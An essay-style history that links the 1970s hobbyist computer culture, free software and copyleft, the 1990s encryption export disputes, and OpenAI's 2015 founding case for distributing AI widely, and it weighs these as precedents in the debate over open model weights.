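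The Technics historian thinks most of these buyers had already learned to love computers at work or at university, on machines that descended from military research. In 1955–56 engineers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory built a small transistor computer, the TX-0, to test technology for an air-defence system. Once the TX-0 had shown that the design worked, the project no longer needed it, so researchers could use it alone and get answers at once instead of handing in punched cards and coming back later. Some of them never wanted to work any other way. One of the engineers in charge, Ken Olsen, then founded the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) to sell small computers that their users would run themselves. DEC's PDP-8, which came out in 1965 at $18,000, sold about 50,000 units over fifteen years. When MITS announced the Altair as the world's first minicomputer kit, customers who had used a PDP-8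 in a laboratory already knew what a minicomputer was.

Homebrew's membership supports this account. The profiles Moore printed include a senior analyst at the time-sharing company Tymshare, an applications engineer from the chip maker Fairchild and a man who serviced scientific instruments. Even in the club with the strongest countercultural connections, plenty of members had learned their skills in the industry Moore was complaining about.

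Still, "neither necessary nor sufficient" is a severe test, since cheap chips were not sufficient either. Intel had sold microprocessors since 1971, and IBM and DEC could have bought them, yet they left the home market to a mail-order firm in Albuquerque. A more useful question is what would have been different without the counterculture. The Altair would still have gone on sale, and the New Jersey and Chicago clubs would probably still have met. In 1977, the year the Apple II came out, the calculator maker Commodore and Tandy, which owned a chain of electronics shops, also released ready-built home computers. Neither company owed much to the *Whole Earth Catalog*. Personal computers would very likely have arrived by about then whatever had happened in San Francisco.

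Turner calls Brand's story a myth that contains "several grains of truth". The main features of a personal computer, including a keyboard, a small processor and the feeling of having the machine to oneself, were all available by 1972, and most of them came out of well-funded laboratories. But at that time a "personal" computer meant one small enough for a single person. Turner traces the idea that it might also free that person from bureaucracies to the Catalog and its readers. For Alan Kay, the Catalog encouraged work he had already begun. He had proposed a portable computer by 1967 and first saw the Catalog in 1969, when he remembers thinking, "Oh yeah, that's the right idea." Later he and the librarian at Xerox PARC bought a copy of every book in the Whole Earth Truck Store for the laboratory's library.

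Computing got a good deal from the counterculture, though not the machine itself. Albrecht's group set out to teach people who were not engineers. "I wanted to give away ideas," said Albrecht, who named the Catalog as a heavy influence. His newspaper used the Catalog's equipment to lay out its first issues. Its January 1975 cover showed an Altair standing in a desert, as if it were another tool for going back to the land, like a backpack or a handsaw.

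The counterculture also gave hobbyists a flattering story about themselves, in which they had seized the computer from a "priesthood", as Nelson called it, and given it to the people. *BYTE* ran an article on this priesthood in October 1976, and the previous month's cover had shown a T-shirt with Nelson's word "cyber-crud" and a raised fist. The story left out time-sharing and the minicomputer, on which many hobbyists had learned to program. People could adopt the story without adopting Moore's politics. David Bunnell, who had run the Altair's newsletter, told readers of his new magazine in 1977 that personal computers, much like handguns, had already spread beyond most government regulation, and he called the computer "your equalizer".

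This history is a mixed precedent for supporters of open AI who hope to repeat the 1970s. Campaigning strongly influenced what people expected of their computers and how freely they shared what they knew. It did much less to lower the price, which had to fall before most of them could own a computer.

### The BASIC tape

BASIC, a programming language for beginners, made the Altair much more useful. Instead of setting switches, a user could type an instruction such as PRINT 2+2 and get an answer. Bill Gates and Paul Allen wrote a version for the Altair and licensed it to MITS in February 1975. The smallest edition needed 4,096 bytes of memory, sixteen times what came with the kit.

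MITS advertised the Altair with a camper van. MITS's *Computer Notes* (1975) describes the van, which carried an Altair with a terminal, printer, disk drive and BASIC, and set out in late April on a trial run through Texas. It stopped at a Palo Alto hotel on 5 and 6 June, where Moore counted more than 150 people in the room. According to Levy's *Hackers*, somebody there picked up a punched paper tape of BASIC. Dan Sokol, a club member, then copied it and gave the copies away at a Homebrew meeting, asking everyone who took one to bring back two.

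Gates (1976) responded on 3 February with *An Open Letter to Hobbyists*, in which he accused most of them of stealing their software. They seemed to believe, he wrote, that "Hardware must be paid for, but software is something to share." He and Allen had hired a third programmer, Monte Davidoff, and the three of them had written the first version of BASIC in two months, then spent most of the following year improving and documenting it. The computer time alone was worth more than $40,000. Fewer than 10 percent of Altair owners had bought BASIC, and the royalties from hobbyists came to less than $2 for each hour of work. "Who can afford to do professional work for nothing?" he asked. He argued that nobody would write good software if nobody paid for it, but that with enough money he would gladly hire ten programmers and "deluge the hobby market" with it.

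Three person-years is about 6,000 hours, so at under $2 an hour the hobbyists had paid the partners less than $12,000, a poor return. The 10 percent figure is weaker evidence of theft than it looks, because it counts all Altair owners, not just those who used BASIC. An Altair couldn't run BASIC with only the memory it was sold with, so some owners must have had no use for a copy. Gates also gave the value of the computer time, which may not be what the partners paid for it.

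### How the hobbyists answered

Robert Reiling, who had taken over the Homebrew Computer Club's newsletter from Moore, printed the letter in the January issue and joked that it was the only MITS "software" the club had ever reproduced. The next month he published a reply from Mike Hayes, who ran an electronics business in Washington state. Reiling thought the reply might represent what most hobbyists believed.

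Hayes argued that Gates had underpriced his product and sold it badly, not that software should be free. He said MITS was "chuckling all the way to the bank" because BASIC had made people want a computer they would otherwise have bought only as a frustrating novelty. If Gates had earned $2 an hour, Hayes wrote, that was what his work was worth on the free market. He added that it was perhaps "uncool" marketing for Gates to call all his future customers thieves.

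This makes it hard to accept the explanation of Herb Grosch, a *Computerworld* columnist, who blamed a "counterculture attitude" that private property was obsolete. The objections on record are mostly about price. Noguchi reported that some companies charged from $75 to $500 for software. French called $500 absurd for a hobbyist, like selling someone a stereo and then asking $500 for each record. He also believed that copyright law let people copy materials for their own use. Reiling came closest to the position Gates was attacking when he said many hobbyists thought manufacturers should supply software for the cost of reproducing it. Several already did. Apple soon took the same position, which it could afford to do because it made its money from hardware. In 1976 it advertised a philosophy of providing software "free or at minimal cost", as the Slashdot contributor destinyland recalls in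 *When 20-Year-Old Bill Gates Fought the World's First Software Pirates*.

The club had rules about sharing as well. Eight months before Gates's letter, a member had donated some programming tools, and Moore told everyone they now had a responsibility to use them without private or commercial deals. He evidently thought donated software could come with conditions. But nobody had donated the BASIC that members copied and passed on.

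### Tiny BASIC

Some hobbyists wrote their own version of BASIC. In September 1975 the People's Computer Company published *Design Notes for Tiny BASIC*, a plan by Allison and Happy Lady (1975) for a language with as few features as possible. It would have no decimals, sines, cosines or arrays (numbered lists of values), so it would fit in a small memory. They meant it for people who had just got a computer, knew little about software and wanted to write simple programs without using the machine's own numeric codes.

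Readers sent in working versions. In January 1976 Dennis Allison, who taught at Stanford, and Bob Albrecht started a magazine to print them, *Dr. Dobb's Journal of Tiny BASIC Calisthenics & Orthodontia*. "Dobb" combined Dennis and Bob, and "Orthodontia" set up a pun in the subtitle, "Running Light Without Overbyte". The magazine printed entire programs for readers to type in, study and alter. Both the Tiny BASIC design and the magazine came out before Gates's letter, though later histories, including destinyland's, tend to present Tiny BASIC as the programmers' answer to him. It did become a rival to his product.

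People kept saying they would pay for BASIC if it cost less, so Tom Pittman, a Homebrew member, wrote a Tiny BASIC for another microprocessor and charged $5. According to Levy, orders came in, even though anyone could have copied this version too.

Tiny BASIC has a better claim to be the ancestor of open source than Homebrew's tape-swapping does. Writers on open source often credit the tape-swapping, but Box of Cables' *Bill Gates was right* disputes that view. The copied tape held machine code, which was very hard to read or change, and the people who wrote the code objected to the copying. Tiny BASIC's programmers published their own work so that others could learn from it. A company that releases its own model's weights is doing something closer to what they did, whereas AI companies' current complaints about distillation resemble Gates's letter.

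### Who was right?

Gates was right that people would pay for software and that the money would fund a great deal of it. Liedtke (2025) put the market value of Microsoft, which Gates and Allen built on Altair BASIC, at about $2.8 trillion. Gates was also right that volunteers would struggle to produce all the software people needed. The Southern California Computer Society, which grew to about 8,000 members, responded to Microsoft's prices by planning a royalty-free program library that local branches would copy and distribute. The society then fell out with the publisher of its magazine, lost thousands of dollars of members' money to a fraudulent supplier who went by "Colonel Winthrop", and disappeared in 1978. In 1980, Congress confirmed that copyright covered computer programs. The owner of a program could make a backup but could not make copies for other club members.

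Hayes was right about how to sell BASIC. Microsoft licensed it to computer makers, including Commodore and Apple, which built it into their machines and included its cost in the price. Their customers had little reason to copy it. The free copies may even have helped Microsoft by making its version the one hobbyists already knew.

Gates was wrong to treat his question about working for nothing as rhetorical. When he asked it, programmers were already writing Tiny BASIC for nothing, though it was a much smaller job than the full language. Much larger projects followed. In 2003 Jobs introduced Apple's web browser, Safari, in front of a slide that read "Open Source: We Think It's Great!" Apple had based the browser on an engine from KDE, a free software project that depended heavily on volunteers.

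## What did free software and the fight over encryption add?

The licence for KDE's browser engine obliged Apple to publish its changes to the code. The idea behind such licences came from Richard Stallman, an MIT programmer who cared less about who owned a computer than about what people could do with its programs.

Most hobbyists in 1975 wanted a computer. Someone who bought an Altair and a BASIC tape owned the hardware but couldn't easily see how BASIC worked and, in Gates's view, had no right to give a friend a copy. Stallman and his allies demanded the right to copy and change code. In the 1990s, programmers who wrote encryption software made a similar demand, but the government thought some code was too dangerous to spread.

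### The hacker ethic

Steven Levy traced the habit of sharing code to MIT in *Hackers, Heroes of the Computer Revolution* (1984). The book's early chapters describe a dozen or so young programmers who gathered around the TX-0, the military test computer that researchers could use alone. Levy summed up their beliefs as a "Hacker Ethic":

- Access to computers, and to anything else that might teach you how the world works, should be "unlimited and total".
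- All information should be free.
- Mistrust authority and promote decentralisation.
- Judge hackers by their hacking, not by their degrees, age, race or position.
- People can use computers to make beautiful things.
- A computer can improve its user's life.

Levy worded these rules about 25 years later. At the time, he writes, "No manifestos were issued." The first rule sounds a lot like Brand's "Access to Computers", but the TX-0 programmers can't have got it from the *Whole Earth Catalog*, which didn't exist yet.

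The hackers' rule about information came from the way they worked. The TX-0 arrived with almost no software, so they wrote their own tools and kept them in a drawer by the console for anyone to use and improve. One popular challenge was to write a short routine that converted the machine's binary numbers to decimal. By combining the best versions and trimming instructions, they got it down to about fifty. Then a hacker named Jenson found a way to do without the usual table of powers of ten, and posted a forty-six-instruction version on a bulletin board.

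Sharing was easy in that room because the group was small, everybody used the same machine, and somebody else had paid for it. Levy also mentions the Midnight Requisitioning Committee, whose members took electronic parts from MIT's storerooms at night and, through "willful blindness", did not think of it as stealing.

This tradition began separately from the Bay Area counterculture, though people moved between them. Peter Deutsch, whom MIT's TX-0 group accepted when he was twelve, later got Resource One's operating system working in San Francisco. *Spacewar*, the game Brand wrote about in *Rolling Stone*, also came from MIT. Levy's book then presented the two groups as one movement. In a passage that O'Reilly reproduces, Levy describes Lee Felsenstein as hoping that the spread of computers would carry the Hacker Ethic through society. Felsenstein did want computers to give people power over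 their political oppressors, but the term "Hacker Ethic" was Levy's.

### "Information wants to be free"

Brand, Kevin Kelly and Ryan Phelan organised a conference around Levy's book in November 1984, at a former army camp north of San Francisco. In *"Hackers" and "Information Wants to Be Free"*, Levy (2014) recalls moderating a session on the hacker ethic that Stallman and Steve Wozniak attended. Two software authors explained how they let people copy their programs and still made some money. One of them, Bob Wallace, worried that his small company might outgrow the method. Wozniak complained that companies sometimes own a good program, decide not to sell it, and stop anyone else from having it.

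Brand then made a remark that people have quoted ever since, though usually only the part that says "information wants to be free". He began by saying that "information wants to be expensive, because it's so valuable", and explained that a fact that reaches somebody when they need it can change the course of their life. But information also wants to be free, he said, because distributing it was becoming ever cheaper. "So you have these two fighting against each other." Wozniak answered, "Information should be free but your time should not."

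Brand later told Levy that he had been riffing on the line "Information Should Be Free" in Levy's book. The slogan therefore has a documented link, through Levy, to the habits of the TX-0 room. But Brand changed the meaning when he replaced "should" with "wants to". The hackers' rule was about what people ought to do, whereas Brand was describing two economic pressures without taking a side. Brand's own page on the phrase, Long Now's *The history of "information wants to be free"*, quotes his 1987 book, in which he predicted endless argument about price, copyright and the morality of casual copying, and said that each round of new devices makes the tension worse.

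People soon dropped the half of Brand's remark about expense. By 1997 a *Wired* columnist was calling "information wants to be free" the single dominant ethic of the digital community. Córdova and Schneier (2024), in *The Hacking of Culture and the Creation of Socio-Technical Debt*, argue that internet companies used the idea as a pretext for building platforms where people share content and the companies harvest their data. The slogan may have made these platforms sound more generous than they were, but advertising would have given the companies enough reason to build them anyway. Brand's full remark fits an AI model's weights much better than the slogan does, because weights are expensive to make and cheap to copy.

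### Stallman's printer

Stallman joined MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in 1971 and worked on its time-sharing system. In *The GNU Project*, he recalls that anyone who saw an unfamiliar program running could ask for its source code, the text that programmers write and edit, then change it or use parts of it in a new program. People at the lab had this freedom over the code although none of them owned the computer, roughly the reverse of the Altair owner's position.

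In 1981 a spin-off company, Symbolics, hired away nearly all the lab's hackers. When the lab bought a new computer the next year, its administrators chose the manufacturer's operating system, which users could not freely share. Buyers of newer computers had to sign a non-disclosure agreement even to get a runnable copy of the operating system. Stallman had already encountered such an agreement when someone refused to give him the source code for the lab's printer control program, which lacked features and made the printer frustrating to use.

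The lab had the printer and people who could have fixed the program, but it didn't have the source code or permission to use it. Ted Nelson had answered cybercrud by saying that somebody could always program the computer differently, but here only the company that held the code could do that.

Stallman quit his job in January 1984 so that MIT could not claim to own what he wrote, though the head of the lab let him keep using its facilities. He set out to write a complete free operating system called GNU, for "GNU's Not Unix". It would be compatible with Unix, a widely used commercial system, so that people could switch easily. Unix also suited volunteers because it consists of hundreds of small programs, each with its own documentation, so people could write replacements separately and expect them to work together. Only the kernel, the core that runs the other programs, needed a small group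 working closely together.

Richard Stallman made the case for free software in *The GNU Manifesto*. According to *Richard Stallman Publishes the GNU Manifesto*, it appeared on pages 30–34 of the March 1985 issue of Dr. Dobb's Journal, the magazine founded to print Tiny BASIC, under the heading "Realizable Fantasies". A reader posted the text to the discussion network Usenet the same month, labelled as a reprint from the magazine.

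Free software reached the public partly through a magazine that Bob Albrecht had helped to start. The magazine brought Stallman readers, but that doesn't show where he got the idea. He had already announced GNU on Usenet in 1983, and in the GNU Manifesto he credits the influence of a computer lab at Harvard that refused to install any program whose source code was not on public display. He mentions neither the Catalog nor Illich there.

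### Would anyone write software for less?

Stallman's moral argument in the manifesto is a version of the golden rule. A seller who restricts copying reduces the use people get from a program, and if everybody did that, everybody would be poorer. He compares paying for copies to paying for air by the litre on a space station. The price might be fair, but everyone would have to wear a metered mask, with cameras to check that they kept it on. He says it would be better to pay for the air plant with a tax and throw the masks away.

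Gates had asked who could afford to do professional work for nothing. Stallman replies that pay would fall but not disappear, since programmers could still sell teaching, support and custom work. He also suggests a tax on new computers, which buyers could direct to software projects of their choice. He argues that people will program for less, since some of the world's best programmers worked at the AI lab for over ten years for far less than they could have earned elsewhere.

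The same example also supports Gates's argument. As Stallman admits, most of those programmers left once somebody offered them a lot of money for similar work. He thinks low-paying organisations can do well if the high-paying ones are gone, but it is doubtful that the high-paying ones would disappear.

Some of the first readers on Usenet were unconvinced. D. Gary Grady of Duke University admired the effort but thought its economics were naive. "Software is not air," he wrote, and he saw no reason to pay a tax so that someone could write COBOL programs. Brad Templeton, who ran a software company, predicted that if Stallman succeeded, nobody would improve Unix for a very long time.

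Templeton was wrong about that, though volunteers did struggle with the hardest part, the kernel. Stallman hoped to have one by the end of 1985, but GNU had no dependable kernel until people combined its programs with Linux, a kernel that the Finnish student Linus Torvalds began in 1991. Programmers have been improving the combined system ever since, many of them paid by companies that use it.

### The four freedoms and copyleft

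The GNU Project's *What is Free Software?* defines a free program by the freedoms its users have. It numbers them from zero because Stallman's group had three freedoms around 1990 and then realised that a more basic one was missing.

0. Run the program as you wish, for any purpose.
1. Study how it works and change it.
2. Give or sell copies to others.
3. Give or sell copies of your changed version.

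Free software can be sold. Stallman charged $150 for a tape of his text editor, Emacs, and buyers could copy it for anyone. Freedoms 1 and 3 require source code, which the definition describes as the form of a program that is best for making changes. People later disagreed about what that would mean for an AI model. "Any purpose" means the user's purpose, even if the developer objects to it, so a licence that excludes businesses or weapons makers is not a free licence. Allowing every use carries little risk for a printer driver, but it could carry a large one for a program that helps people do serious harm.

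A program released as free software can reach most of its users in a form that is not free. MIT released the X Window System, which draws windows on a screen, under a free software licence that allowed almost anything. Computer companies adapted it, added it to their versions of Unix and shipped it without source code, under the usual non-disclosure agreements. As a result, most users had a version they could not study or share.

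Stallman's remedy, copyleft, uses copyright law to stop this. The author keeps the copyright, so nobody may copy or change the program without permission. The licence then gives everyone permission to run, copy, change and distribute it, provided that any version they distribute carries the same terms and includes its source code. A company that distributes a version with added restrictions loses that permission and infringes the copyright. Someone who changes a program but never distributes it doesn't have to share the changes. Most GNU software uses a copyleft licence called the GNU General Public License, or GPL.

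Copyleft therefore needs copyright law, which Gates wanted hobbyists to respect. Li-Chen Wang used the word in 1976, when he published a version of Tiny BASIC with the notice "Copyleft, all wrongs reserved". The notice was a joke and lacked the legal terms that make the GPL work. Stallman says he took the word from a letter that a friend, Don Hopkins, sent him in the mid-1980s.

### What "open source" left out

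In January 1998 Netscape announced that it would release the source code of its web browser, and some free software programmers saw a chance to win over business. The name "free software" was one obstacle. Christine Peterson directed the Foresight Institute, a think tank concerned with nanotechnology and artificial intelligence, which had been holding meetings about computer security. In *How I coined the term 'open source'*, Peterson (2018) explains that newcomers thought "free" meant the price. Experienced programmers would reply that they meant free as in freedom, not free as in beer, which shifted the conversation away from software.

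At a strategy meeting that February, Peterson's ally Todd Anderson slipped her phrase, "open source", into a sentence about something else. A few minutes later another person used it without seeming to notice, and by the end the group had more or less settled on it. (Readers of her article pointed out that a company called Caldera had announced an "open source code model" in 1996.)

Peterson remembers the problem with the old name as a lack of clarity, and says nobody raised political objections to it. The official history of the Open Source Initiative (2006), which began that same month to promote the new name, says the people at the meeting also wanted to distinguish their approach from the "philosophically- and politically-focused label" of free software. Eric Raymond, a founder of the initiative, wrote in *The Origins of 'Open Source'* that they needed "in effect a marketing campaign".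 In a comment under Peterson's article, Raymond adds that he liked her phrase for being "ideologically neutral". He says he said little about marketing at the time because programmers disliked the word, which may be why Peterson doesn't remember any politics.

"Free software" and "open source" cover nearly the same software, but the term "open source" left out the claim that it is wrong to deny users these freedoms. In *Why Open Source Misses the Point of Free Software*, Stallman imagines showing both camps an excellent program that nobody may study or share. The open source enthusiast is surprised that it works so well without open development and asks for a copy, while the free software activist turns it down and supports a project to replace it.

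Stallman also mentions proposals for open source software that restricts how people play films and music. Open development might make such a program more reliable, and so better at controlling the computer's owner. He concedes that the practical argument has persuaded many businesses to use and even write free software, but he worries that people who chose it for its quality will leave when somebody offers them something better.

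### A program that counted as a weapon

Encryption turns a readable message into one that only someone with the right key can read. Until the 1970s, its main users were governments and armies. In 1976 two researchers, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, published the idea of public-key encryption, in which each person has two keys. Each person publishes one key, which anybody can use to lock a message to them, and keeps the other secret to unlock it. Strangers can then write to each other in private without relying on an institution to hand out keys.

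Phil Zimmermann, a programmer and anti-nuclear campaigner in Colorado, built this into a program for home computers called Pretty Good Privacy, or PGP. He gave it away in June 1991, partly in response to a Senate bill that called on makers of communications equipment to let the government read messages when the law allowed. Friends posted copies online, and PGP soon spread abroad.

US law classed strong encryption as a munition, and exporting it required a licence. In 1993 customs agents began investigating whether Zimmermann had exported a munition by allowing an encryption program onto the internet. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. The case was the first big dispute in which the US government treated a program that people were freely copying as a danger to the country.

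The danger for the U.S. government was that encryption would stop its spies and police from reading messages and files. In a statement for a later court case, a State Department official argued that the spread of encryption would help foreign intelligence targets hide information vital to national security. Terrorists and drug smugglers could use it too.

Zimmermann answered in the guide that came with PGP, "If privacy is outlawed, only outlaws will have privacy." He wrote that spies, arms dealers and drug traffickers already had good encryption, but ordinary people and grassroots political groups had no access to an affordable version. This argument is very close to Brand's case for computers in 1972.

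In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a compromise, the Clipper chip. The chip would strongly encrypt telephone calls, but each chip had a built-in key, and two government agencies would each hold half of it. With each call, the chip sent a short block of data containing that call's key, which the government could unlock using the built-in key. An investigator with legal authority could obtain both halves of the built-in key and listen to the call.

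The receiving chip was supposed to reject any call whose block was not genuine. In 1994 Matt Blaze of AT&T found that this check relied on a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values. A user could try made-up blocks until one passed, and then use the strong encryption without giving the government a way in. The public disliked Clipper anyway, hardly anyone bought it, and the government gave up on it within a few years.

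### Cypherpunks and the Electronic Frontier Foundation

Some of the opposition came from the cypherpunks, a Bay Area group that formed in 1992 and argued on a mailing list about using encryption to limit state power. Eric Hughes, a founder, wrote in *A Cypherpunk's Manifesto* (1993) that "Cypherpunks write code", and that they did not much care who disapproved, because "a widely dispersed system can't be shut down." Tim May, another founder, also welcomed the technology but was franker about its risks. In his *Crypto Anarchist Manifesto*, he predicted that governments would object on grounds of national security, drug dealing and tax evasion, and granted that "Many of these concerns will be valid."

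The cypherpunks had personal links to the earlier counterculture. Jude Milhon, who named the group, had worked on Community Memory with Felsenstein. John Gilmore, its third founder, connected free software, the encryption dispute and Brand's circle. He was a founder of Cygnus, one of the first companies to make money from supporting GNU software. In 1990 he had helped Mitch Kapor and John Perry Barlow start the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which defended civil liberties online. Kapor and Barlow knew each other through the WELL, Brand's online community, and Brand served on EFF's board in its early years.

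### Is code speech?

EFF backed the most important lawsuit, which Daniel Bernstein brought in February 1995. As a graduate student at Berkeley, Bernstein had noticed that the export rules covered encryption but not hash functions. A one-way hash function scrambles its input into a fixed-length output that nobody can feasibly work backwards. He thought the distinction absurd, and wrote a program called Snuffle to show how easily a hash becomes a cipher. Simplified, it works like this for each character m of a message:

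c = m ⊕ H(k, earlier encrypted text)

H is the hash function, k is a secret key, and ⊕ combines two strings of bits so that doing it twice restores the original. A recipient who knows k computes the same value of H and combines it with c to recover m. The source code filled less than four printed pages and left out the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything until someone added one.

The State Department told Bernstein that Snuffle was a munition and that he would need a licence to publish the program, his instructions in English or even his academic paper. It withdrew its claim about the paper after he sued. The Commerce Department later administered rules that let anyone export encryption code printed in a book, but required a licence to export the same code on a floppy disk or post it on a website that foreigners could reach. So PGP's supporters exported its source code as books,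 which volunteers in Europe scanned back into computers.

In May 1999 a federal appeal panel ruled for Bernstein by two to one. In the majority opinion, *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, Fletcher (1999) compared a cryptographer's source code to a mathematician's equations. Fletcher held that the First Amendment protects such code because programmers write it for other people to read as well as for machines. The government could not require a licence to publish it under rules that gave officials unlimited discretion, let the President delay an application indefinitely and allowed no court to review a refusal.

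The government had replied that code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can make a computer do something without telling the user anything. Fletcher rejected the idea that "one drop of 'direct functionality'" cancels free speech protection. She pointed out that computers would soon obey spoken commands, and argued that this should not give the government power to license speaking. In dissent, Judge Nelson argued that most people use encryption code to keep their messages secret, not to discuss it or look for ideas in it, and that few of them could understand a line of it. He therefore thought exporting it was more like supplying a device than making a speech.

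Fletcher's argument is the better one for Snuffle, an incomplete program that a researcher wrote to make a point, while Nelson's fits the average PGP user. An AI model's weights are even less like the equations to which Fletcher compared source code, since no programmer wrote them and nobody can read them as an explanation of anything. Fletcher also stressed that the ruling was narrow, writing, "We do not hold that all software is expressive."

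### What the courts settled

A panel of judges ruled in Bernstein's case that the First Amendment protects source code, and EFF's *Bernstein v. US Department of Justice* describes that ruling as the outcome. But the panel's opinion is not binding law anywhere. The court withdrew it less than five months later, on 30 September 1999, when it voted to have a larger group of its judges rehear the case (Hug 1999, *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*).

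The rehearing never took place because the government changed the rules. According to the IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*, from January 2000 the Commerce Department could exempt publicly available encryption source code from licensing. In most cases the publisher only had to email the government a copy or a web address. Bernstein objected to the new rules too. Bernstein (2003) reports in *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* that a government lawyer assured the court that officials did not want an email every time researchers at a conference changed something. In July 2003 the judge dismissed the case because Bernstein faced no concrete threat, without deciding whether the new rules were constitutional.

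*The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003), by a law professor, argues that the government escaped defeat in court by softening its rules whenever a court looked likely to strike them down. Commercial pressure also mattered, because American software companies were losing sales to foreign rivals who could ship strong encryption, and online shopping depended on it. It is hard to say how much the rules would have loosened if either the lawsuits or the commercial pressure had been absent.

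The same professor names *Junger v. Daley*, from April 2000, as the leading case that remains. Peter Junger, who taught law in Ohio, wanted to publish encryption programs with his course materials. A different federal appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But it said judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it. Under the test the court chose, a restriction can stand if it serves a substantial interest other than suppressing ideas and burdens speech no more than necessary. A publisher can therefore challenge a restriction in court by arguing that code is speech, but may still lose.

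### How encryption differs from a general-purpose tool

Besides the claim about speech, the dispute produced two arguments that people now make about AI models. One, made by Hughes, was that nobody can recall every copy of a program once it has spread. He was right about PGP, and the same is true of published weights. But this is only an argument against governments trying to recover the copies. Before publication, the impossibility of recall is a reason for more care, because a mistake will be permanent.

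Zimmermann argued that criminals had good encryption anyway. This was plausible for arms dealers and intelligence agencies, which could pay for it. But if ordinary people couldn't afford it before PGP, neither could ordinary criminals, and a free program helped both. Anyone making this argument therefore needs evidence about who already has the tool in question, and the answer may differ between a drug cartel and a teenager with a grudge.

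These arguments worked as well as they did partly because encryption does only one job, which is to keep information from people who don't have the key. It can help people hide a bomb plot, but not build the bomb. A general-purpose model can write a letter, find a flaw in a bank's software or explain a laboratory procedure, so the harm from releasing one depends on everything it can do, including things its developer has not thought to test.

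Encryption also mostly protects the person who uses it. If everyone on a street starts using PGP, their messages are safer from thieves and from each other, and the main losers are investigators. Fletcher noted that the public had an interest in the case for this reason, as potential recipients of "encryption's bounty". Publishing the source code doesn't weaken the protection, because it depends on a key that each user keeps secret, and it helps outsiders find mistakes. Zimmermann designed the cipher in the first version of PGP himself, and he replaced it in the next version after a cryptographer showed him that it was weak. An AI developer who publishes weights has no such key to keep secret, so outsiders can train away the model's refusals as well as find its faults.

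The mathematics of encryption also favours small users. A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of an attacker who tries them all, but adds almost no work for the user. A machine testing a trillion keys a second could try every 40-bit key, the length US exporters could generally ship in the early 1990s, in about a second. It would need about ten billion billion years to try every 128-bit key, the length used by the second version of PGP. A home computer in 1992 could therefore encrypt a message that the richest government could not decrypt by brute force. A language model gives its owner no such advantage. Someone who runs one on a laptop can do a great deal with it, but an organisation with a data centre can run a larger model, or thousands of copies of the same one.

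## How did the ideal enter AI between 2015 and 2025?

The founders of OpenAI worried about the same imbalance. They feared that one organisation, most likely Google, would build an AI far more powerful than anyone else's, and they proposed to prevent this by giving AI to everybody. In its founding statement of 11 December 2015, OpenAI (2015) described itself as a non-profit research company and said that AI should be "an extension of individual human wills" and "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible".

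OpenAI's website has that wording today, but two early sources end the sentence with "as is possible safely". Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reproduced the press release with that ending on the day it came out, and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* quoted the same ending from OpenAI's website a day later. Otherwise the press release and the current page match almost word for word. The shorter ending may be nearly as old, because the blogger Scott Alexander quoted it on 17 December, unless he trimmed the sentence himself. Without "safely", the promise no longer treats danger as a reason to hold something back, and its only stated limit is what is possible.

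Emails that became public after Elon Musk sued OpenAI show how Musk and Sam Altman, its first co-chairs, arrived at the idea. In May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, told Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't stop itself from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. In June he proposed building the first general AI and using it "for individual empowerment", which he thought was the safest version of the future. He also suggested that five people decide how to use the technology in unclear cases. One of the five was Bill Gates, who had once accused most hobbyists of stealing his software. Musk drafted the announcement's phrase about human wills three days before the launch, in an email where he also reminded Altman that the whole point of the announcement was "to attract top talent".

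### Many AIs against one

On launch day Musk and Altman explained their reasoning to Steven Levy, whose *Hackers* had set down the hacker ethic. Elektor's *OpenAI: Taming Superintelligence by Sharing It* quotes several of their answers. Together with the emails, they amount to this argument:

1. Somebody will build AI that surpasses human intelligence, and nobody can prevent it.
2. If only one such AI exists, nothing can counter it when it goes wrong or falls into bad hands.
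3. AI should therefore reach everyone, as an extension of each person, much as email and phone apps already are.
4. Most people are good, so most of these AIs will serve good ends.
5. Many AIs together can then stop the occasional bad actor.

Levy asked whether this would also empower "Dr. Evil". Musk said they had debated that question quite a bit. Altman answered that humanity already restrains its bad members by collective force, and that many AIs would do the same.

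In an interview nine months later, *Elon Musk on How to Build the Future* (Altman, 2016), Musk added that a powerful AI with one owner would be worth stealing, and that a dictator or a foreign intelligence agency might take it. He described the "democratization of AI technology" as only the best alternative he could come up with, and thought people would also need a fast connection between their brains and their computers.

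The argument depends on the AIs being roughly equal and on harm being about as easy to stop as to cause. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, acknowledged the first condition in March 2016 when he wrote that many agents with "about the same capabilities" could keep a bad actor in check. Brand had likewise trusted many modest computers to repair the damage done by a few big ones, but he was mostly interested in what people would make with them. Musk and Altman were thinking about a balance of power, which is closer to David Bunnell's comparison of personal computers with handguns.

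Altman also told Levy that everything the group developed would be available to everyone, and that people who adapted it would not have to share their versions. So he wanted open source without Stallman's copyleft. OpenAI promised less in its founding statement. It said it would share any patents and "strongly" encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts or code, but it did not promise to publish trained models.

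The best direct evidence of a link to the earlier movements is that OpenAI's list of advisers included Alan Kay, who had designed the Dynabook and had recognised the *Whole Earth Catalog* as "the right idea" in 1969. Kay belonged to both circles, but that doesn't show that he influenced the statement, and the surviving emails about its wording passed between Musk, Altman and Brockman. Levy is a weaker link because he was the interviewer, and the founders mention neither hackers nor the counterculture in their best-known answers. "Individual empowerment" sounds like Brand's personal power, but similar wording alone doesn't show that one came from the other.

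### What if AI advances suddenly?

Alexander (2015) replied within a week in *Should AI Be Open?* He asked readers to imagine that the elites of the 1920s, afraid that one nation will monopolise the atomic bomb, discover a kind of bomb that anyone can build from Model T engine parts, but that destroys a hemisphere unless it is built exactly right. The elites declare victory over monopoly and send instructions to every household in the world.

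Alexander thought the founders should worry about Dr. Amoral rather than Dr. Evil. Dr. Amoral means no harm but wants to finish first, and he moves faster than Dr. Good because he skips the testing, while she tests an AI for as long as it takes. She can win only if most of the best researchers join her and keep a lead. If she publishes what she has found, Dr. Amoral can download it and run it without testing, so the least careful person determines how fast everyone moves.

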